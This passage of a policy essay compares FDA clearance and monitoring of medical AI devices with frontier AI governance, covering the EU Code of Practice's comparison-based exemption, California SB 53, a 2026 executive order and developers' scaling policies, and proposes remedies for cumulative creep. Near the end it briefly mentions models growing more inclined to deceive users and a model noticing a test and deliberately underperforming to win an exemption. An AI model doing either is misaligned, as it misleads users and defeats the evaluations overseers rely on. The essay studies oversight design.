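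Detecting a decline in a device's performance takes many cases. Suppose an alert catches 95% of true cases when the FDA clears it but later catches only 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers need about 150 scans that actually show the condition. If 3% of scans show it, they must re-read about 5,000 randomly chosen scans to find that many. If one scan in a thousand shows it, they must re-read 150,000. One hospital cannot do this for a product that covers a hundred findings, which is a good reason for the national registry that the College of Radiology proposed. A registry could collect cases from everywhere, although someone would still need to establish the right answer for each case without relying on the software.

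Lenz doubts that the FDA will trade less review before sale for more monitoring afterward. FDA guidance has for years allowed data gathered after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to act on it. The FDA may also need new powers for some of the monitoring ideas. A regulator that requires less evidence before sale has to be able to compel the promised monitoring and pull the product if the results are bad.

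### Models that someone else controls

A company that builds a medical chatbot often rents the underlying model from another firm, which can change it without asking. The FDA invited suggestions on how device makers could detect and respond to such changes, for example through contracts or technical controls. Innolitics has proposed repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced updates. These updates are an unusual case of scope creep because the product can change while its maker does nothing.

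The agency also suggested a voluntary master file, in which a model developer would confidentially give the FDA information on a model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use and that each device maker would still have to prove its own product. The FDA asks what would make such files useful when developers have little incentive to disclose anything. The files would help reviewers see when a product line had moved to a new kind of model, but outside researchers would learn nothing from them because they would be confidential.

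The FDA proposes no separate system for agents, meaning software that plans and carries out several steps or uses other programs. It asks whether agents need extra tests and oversight.

### The camps, and policy by precedent

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, roughly ten times as many as on the petition. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and device companies all commented.

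Provider groups pressed the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. Vaidya (2026) summed up their position in the headline *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Their position matches the College of Radiology's complaint about unpaid checking. After an FDA committee met on generative AI in late 2024, the device industry trade group AdvaMed maintained that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the College wanted the agency to update its pathways, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*.

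In the petition dispute, the National Center for Health Research had already asked for a review close to the one the FDA gives drugs. For tools that influence clinical decisions, it wanted prospective evidence of benefit to patients, not just accuracy on stored images. Requiring this evidence for every added finding would stop most additions, since only a handful of AI devices have ever had a prospective trial of patient benefit. It seems a reasonable minimum for software in the highest-risk corner of the FDA's grid, which would act alone in a life-threatening emergency.

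None of these proposals is likely to become policy soon. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime the agency made policy by precedent, authorising its first change control plans in 2020, before Congress wrote them into law.

The same thing has begun with generative AI. On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product built on a language model, through the ordinary 510(k) process. According to Innolitics, the model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol governs the clinical content and a clinician supervises. The design is cautious, and the clearance looks easy to defend. But the clearance also makes UpDoc an eligible predicate, so the next maker can propose a slightly looser protocol or slightly lighter supervision and argue that the two products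 are substantially equivalent. It can do so even if the FDA has not finished reading its 500 letters.

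## Do the lessons carry over to frontier AI models?

A medical chatbot often runs on a model that its maker rents from another company, and the FDA reviews only the chatbot. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, release new versions every few months, and no US or EU statute requires them to get permission first. But they do compare new models with old ones, and European rules already reduce their duties when the comparison is favourable.

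### A European rule that works by comparison

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the risk of widespread harm from the most advanced capabilities. CSET's *How to Comply with the AI Act* (2025) gives the current cut-off as 10²⁵ floating-point operations in training. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as voluntary. Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

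Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer must identify a model's risks, test for them, decide whether they are acceptable, and give the EU's AI Office a written report by the time the model goes on the market. Normally, the developer must also have independent outside experts test the model. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing it.

A developer has fewer obligations for what the Code calls a "similarly safe or safer model". To use this category, the developer first chooses a safe reference model for each risk, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation or loss of human control over the model. A reference model must either have reached the market before 10 July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must know the reference model in detail, including its architecture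 and safeguards, and must have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer has looked for ways the harm could come about and foresees none that differ materially from those of the reference model.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
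- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tool access or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

Where information is missing, the developer has to leave a wide enough safety margin.

If a model qualifies, the developer doesn't need an outside evaluation for that risk before release, and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to test the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates otherwise required for its most capable models. Under the Code, it doesn't have to publish a summary of the model's report either. It must still do its own assessment, explain the comparison to the AI Office and report serious incidents.

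| | 510(k) clearance | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the comparator | The maker | The developer, for each risk |
| What can serve | Most legally marketed devices outside Class III | A model on the market before 10 July 2025, or one that went through full assessment |
| What must match | Intended use, and technology or demonstrated safety and effectiveness | Ways the harm could happen, benchmark scores, and relevant characteristics |
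| Who judges the match | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which reports its reasons |
| What the match brings | Permission to sell | No outside evaluation and fewer reports |
| If the comparator proves unsafe | No automatic effect on later devices | Six months to find another reference or meet the full duties |

### Where the two tests differ

Aidoc could cite a competitor's stroke alert as a predicate without access to the competitor's algorithm. The Code, however, requires developers to have inside knowledge of the reference model, so in practice they will mostly cite their own models.

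Models on the market before 10 July 2025 can become references without an assessment under the Code, much as devices on sale before 28 May 1976 became predicates without FDA review. The old models matter less, though, because a device from the 1960s might be dangerous because it was crude, whereas an AI model from early 2025 is mostly less able to help an attacker than today's models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. A new model that scores no higher than those is well behind the frontier of late 2026, so the exemption by date mainly helps developers of smaller and cheaper models.

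The Code also compares models by their scores, which is better than comparing them by resemblance. If model C scores no higher than B, and B no higher than A, then C scores no higher than A. A chain of such comparisons cannot drift upwards if developers apply the rule strictly. Drift can come only from the allowances for measurement error and minor gains. Suppose a model gets 60% on a test of laboratory skills in virology, and each successor gains two points, which its developer considers too few to matter. After ten releases the score is 80%, though no single comparison showed a gain of more than two points.

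It is unclear whether the Code permits such a chain, though nothing in the text expressly forbids it. A model that qualified by comparison still goes through its developer's own assessment, and the AI Office still receives a report on it, so it seems to meet the conditions to serve as a reference itself. On a stricter reading, a model without outside evaluation could be said never to have completed the full assessment, because the Code elsewhere treats the exempted steps as part of it.

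In the Code, "model" usually covers all the versions that together create a risk, including the most advanced and those with the fewest safeguards, but when developers compare models it means a single version. This is practical, since they cannot run a benchmark on a whole family of models at once, but the comparison leaves out the versions' combined risk.

FDA reviewers decide whether a device matches its predicate, but under the Code the developer makes the comparison itself, and the exemption removes the outside testers most likely to prove the developer wrong. The third condition makes this worse because it concerns known differences, and a developer that has not looked hard will know of fewer. The AI Office can question the reasoning in the report, but the model may already be on sale.

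Outsiders would also have trouble finding a chain of comparisons between AI models. Youssef and colleagues could trace breast cancer software back to a fracture detector because the FDA publishes a summary of each clearance. An AI developer that relies on the comparison does not have to publish even a summary of its model report, and the AI Office treats what it receives as confidential.

The Code is clearly stricter than the 510(k) process in one respect. If a reference model loses its status, a developer relying on it has six months to find another or meet all the duties it had skipped. A medical device can keep its clearance even after a serious recall of its predicate.

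It is too early to say how much developers will use the category. The evaluation group METR expected some demand for it. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, came out a month after the Code and has a separate section for similarly safe or safer models.

### When a changed model gets a fresh look

Under the Code, a developer has to update its report and repeat the assessment when its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. That could happen because of further training, access to new tools, more computing power per answer, a serious incident or better test methods. If the developer plans the change, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the report for its most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose abilities have not changed. In between, it runs lighter tests at points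 it sets itself, such as after a certain amount of time or computing power.

These triggers go beyond the 510(k) rule on changes, which requires a maker to file again after a significant change to its own device. A developer also has to respond to changes in how the model is used, for example when other companies build it into new systems. By contrast, when a hospital starts using additional devices, the ones it already has don't need new clearances.

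California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a simpler trigger. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The developer has to judge whether a change is substantial, much as a device maker judges whether one is significant. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material modification within 30 days with a justification. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), notes that the law does not define "material modification".

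The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) addresses accumulation in one place, its threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model. The bill counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications together with that of the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. But the total determines only whether the law applies to the model, and does not trigger a new review each time it grows.

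In October 2025, when the Future of Privacy Forum published *California's SB 53*, New York was still considering its own bill, the RAISE Act. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

The companies' own frameworks have sometimes been more exact than the laws. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed that way. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines raw computing power with more efficient training methods, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. Google DeepMind's first Frontier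 Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

Anthropic's wording set the baseline at the last model with a full assessment, not the last release. If each release raises effective compute by 30%, no single release comes close to a fourfold increase, but the sixth brings the total to 1.3⁶, or about 4.8 times the starting point, and a comprehensive assessment is due. If developers measured from the latest release, these increases would never trigger one.

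### The idea of an FDA for AI, and what followed

Some people wanted a much stronger trigger, with no frontier model going on sale until a regulator had approved it. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on lessons from the FDA to recommend that foundation models need approval before release, with the burden of proof on the developer, continuing evaluation, and direct access for regulators. This proposal resembles the FDA's premarket approval far more than its 510(k).

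In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell thought that approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if it were copied over unchanged. The regulated product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms, the harms can spread beyond the user, and responsibility is divided among many companies. They left open the possibility of approval regulation later, and suggested that regulators could learn from other AI rules and from better tests.

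Legislators mostly chose to require disclosure. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required safety procedures before training and annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 left out both requirements, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

The US government then moved towards control over releases without a new statute. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency designates "covered frontier models" with the help of a classified test of cyber abilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The order expressly does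 not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its sister model Fable from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

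The Center, a progressive think tank critical of the administration, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Commentators with other politics agree on this point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), for instance, describes an involuntary system of pre-approval. The regulator's own powers may therefore have grown by increments that nobody reviewed as a whole.

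The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The executive order does not address updates, so developers cannot tell from it whether a retrained version of a covered model needs another 30 days.

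The resulting process is unlike anything proposed in the earlier debate. The 510(k) is lenient, but the FDA publishes the test it applies, its deadlines, a summary of most clearances and, at least in the Harrison.ai case, its reasons for a refusal. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, but finds that companies cannot tell what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last, or how to appeal. A secret process can be strict with one model and lenient with the next, and outsiders could not detect scope creep in it with any of the methods that worked for medical devices.

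### Where the analogy holds

Frontier developers release models often enough for small changes to accumulate between thorough reviews. Under the Code, a developer can skip a six-monthly update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month.

Developers also have the same practical reason as device makers to rely on earlier work. The Code lets a developer reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. This is sensible because repeating an expensive biology test after a minor update wastes the time of scarce experts. But as releases become more frequent, more of each assessment consists of inherited results. A developer might carry over the same biology results through four updates, with a good argument each time, and end up with a model whose current version has never been through a biology test.

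The FDA's experience is a reason not to rely on a good track record here. Its reviewers found faults even in submissions from experienced device makers, so we should expect faults in some comparisons by experienced AI developers too. When a comparison wins an exemption under the Code, outside evaluators do not see it before release.

No one reviews all the products on the market together, either. De Mooy points out that laws and policies attach duties to individual models, while important abilities increasingly come from systems in which several models call one another, share memory and use tools. A hospital that runs fifteen separately tested alerts on one screen has a small version of this problem. Those alerts interact mostly through radiologists' attention. When models act on their own, one model's output can become another's instruction, and an error can spread without a person in between.

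### Where it breaks down

A 510(k) reviewer first asks whether two devices have the same intended use. A frontier model has no intended use in that sense, because people use the same model to write software, plan holidays and ask about chest pain. No regulator clears it for specific uses, so there is no label to measure scope creep against.

A frontier model's abilities are also hard to determine. Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, observes that frontier models have no fixed capability ceiling and that their behaviour shifts with fine-tuning, supporting software and the setting in which people use them. A model that looks unremarkable when tested alone could become a powerful hacking tool inside an automated system. By contrast, the FDA can learn most of what matters about a fracture detector by testing it on fractures.

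A single frontier AI release can also add many abilities at once. Medical devices usually expand in small steps, and even Aidoc's jump to eleven findings consisted of eleven alerts of a familiar kind. The government reacted to Mythos because that one model was a marked advance, not because small steps had added up. A comparison with the previous model would have caught the advance immediately, because Mythos would have failed the condition on benchmark scores. The more urgent question for frontier AI may therefore be whether reviewers are ready for a large jump, which remedies for creep do little to address.

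The possible harm is also much wider. A missed brain bleed injures one patient, whereas SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A regulator can learn from device recalls and correct a rule that was too lax, as long as somebody notices the failures. It cannot responsibly wait for catastrophes to correct its rules for frontier models, and a run of releases without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. After 30 releases without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be as high as 9.5%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 releases (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05).

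Some releases also cannot be undone. Device makers can patch or withdraw a faulty program, but a developer cannot take back a model's parameters once people have downloaded them.

Comparing a new product with an older one is easier to justify for frontier AI than for medicine, however, because nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe in absolute terms. A developer may have an older model that millions of people have used and attacked for a year, with incidents at least partly on record. If a new model is no better at virology or hacking than the old one and has equally strong safeguards, that year of use is probably stronger evidence about misuse than a few weeks of laboratory testing. Comparison also lets the few qualified evaluators concentrate on the models that really are new.

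This argument works best for misuse, where a weaker model is usually safer. It is less convincing for loss of control. A new version could score slightly lower on every benchmark and still be more inclined to deceive its users, because of a training change that its developer thought harmless. The Code includes such tendencies in the comparison, but lightweight benchmarks measure ability much better. The drafters also foresaw that a model might notice a test and deliberately underperform, in which case its low score would exempt it.

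The history of device clearances is therefore most useful for the routine part of frontier AI governance: updates, cheaper versions, added tools and exemptions based on comparison with earlier models. It is much less useful when a developer announces an ability that no earlier model had.

### Four possible remedies

A fixed baseline would stop small allowances from adding up, because every new version would be compared with the same reference. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy for developers behind the frontier, shows how this could work. It treats a model as safe to develop and deploy if, among other things, the model scores substantially lower on tests of dangerous abilities than human experts and frontier models of early 2024. The comparison stays with early 2024 models even after better ones appear.

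Feng and colleagues found that comparison with the first version becomes too lax once a product has improved a lot. For dangerous abilities, a fixed reference becomes too strict instead. Almost any strong model today would exceed early 2024 levels, so the comparison would no longer distinguish between models. The European drafters raised the same objection to the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. They had assumed the duties would apply to five to fifteen providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would soon pass the threshold and asked the Commission to update it.

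A reference that moves with the frontier also has a defect, because an ability can become common without becoming less dangerous. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. Guarding such a model achieves little, since thieves could get a better one for free. But under this rule, each stronger open release lowers the protection required for other developers' models, and nobody has to decide that the new level is acceptable.

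A better fixed baseline is a description of harm, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through producing a pathogen. The Code already requires developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A tier defined by harm does not go out of date when a better model appears. However, developers write their own tiers and can revise them, so the baseline can still change. The Code requires a changelog for each revision, which helps if someone at the AI Office reads the old versions.

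The EU could also prevent chains of references with a simple rule that a model may serve as a reference only if outside evaluators have tested it. Congress adopted a similar rule for medical devices with change control plans. A developer could still compare many models with one well-tested reference, but could not use one exempted model as the reference for the next.

The most direct remedy for creep is to limit the total change since the last full assessment, as Anthropic's fourfold rule of 2024 did. Assessors can apply such a limit without deciding whether a particular update is material, and an auditor can check the arithmetic. But the limit misses changes it doesn't measure. De Mooy notes that inexpensive steps after training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, can change what a model can do without crossing a computing threshold, and giving a model a web browser uses no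 training compute. Anthropic's six-month clause partly dealt with this by counting time as well. A better limit would also count new tools, longer periods of unsupervised work and gains on tests of dangerous abilities. This index would be crude, but it only has to show when a model should be reassessed, and a false alarm would lead to only one extra assessment.

Periodic review of the whole system works even when nobody has noticed a change. The Code's six-monthly updates and yearly framework assessments are examples, and Feng and colleagues suggested something similar for medical software. Scheduled reviews also pick up changes outside the model, such as new attack methods.

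A developer can replace a model within six months, so a review could easily concern one that is no longer current. The Code reduces this problem by requiring a separate assessment of the replacement before release. But it does not require a review that covers everything a developer has on the market together, including the agents and tools that connect its models. Its broad definition of a model and its provision for joint reports on several models would allow such a review.

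Such a review also needs staff. The European drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and were particularly worried that nobody there was assigned to monitor frontier AI. In the United States, the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would introduce independent audits, according to De Mooy. An auditor who could rerun a sample of tests on the current models would find out whether inherited results still held, while a yearly audit of paperwork would add little.

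The last remedy is to base review on the type of claim. In Shrestha's reading of the clearance records, the FDA most closely examined software that made a new kind of claim, and was less strict about software extended to new organs. Frontier developers make few formal claims, so the equivalent trigger would be a new kind of ability. A model that started to find and exploit software flaws by itself, or to run AI research experiments without supervision, would get a full outside review, but a model that became somewhat better at familiar tasks would not. The Code's first condition for a similarly safe model works roughly this way, since a model with a materially different route to harm can't get the exemption, whatever its benchmark scores.

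This is the only one of the four aimed at sudden jumps, and it would send evaluators where they are most needed. But a device maker has to put its claim on the label, whereas a new ability in an AI model may go unnoticed until a user finds it, so developers would need broad, open-ended testing to know that the trigger had been met. Abilities also overlap. For example, helping a programmer fix a flaw is similar to helping an attacker use it.

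The choice of types matters too. The executive order's test covers only cyber abilities, so a model with an unprecedented ability to design toxins but average hacking skills would not become a covered model. A regulator that reviews by type has to keep adding types, and it would most likely find the ones it has missed through the total-change limit and the periodic review.
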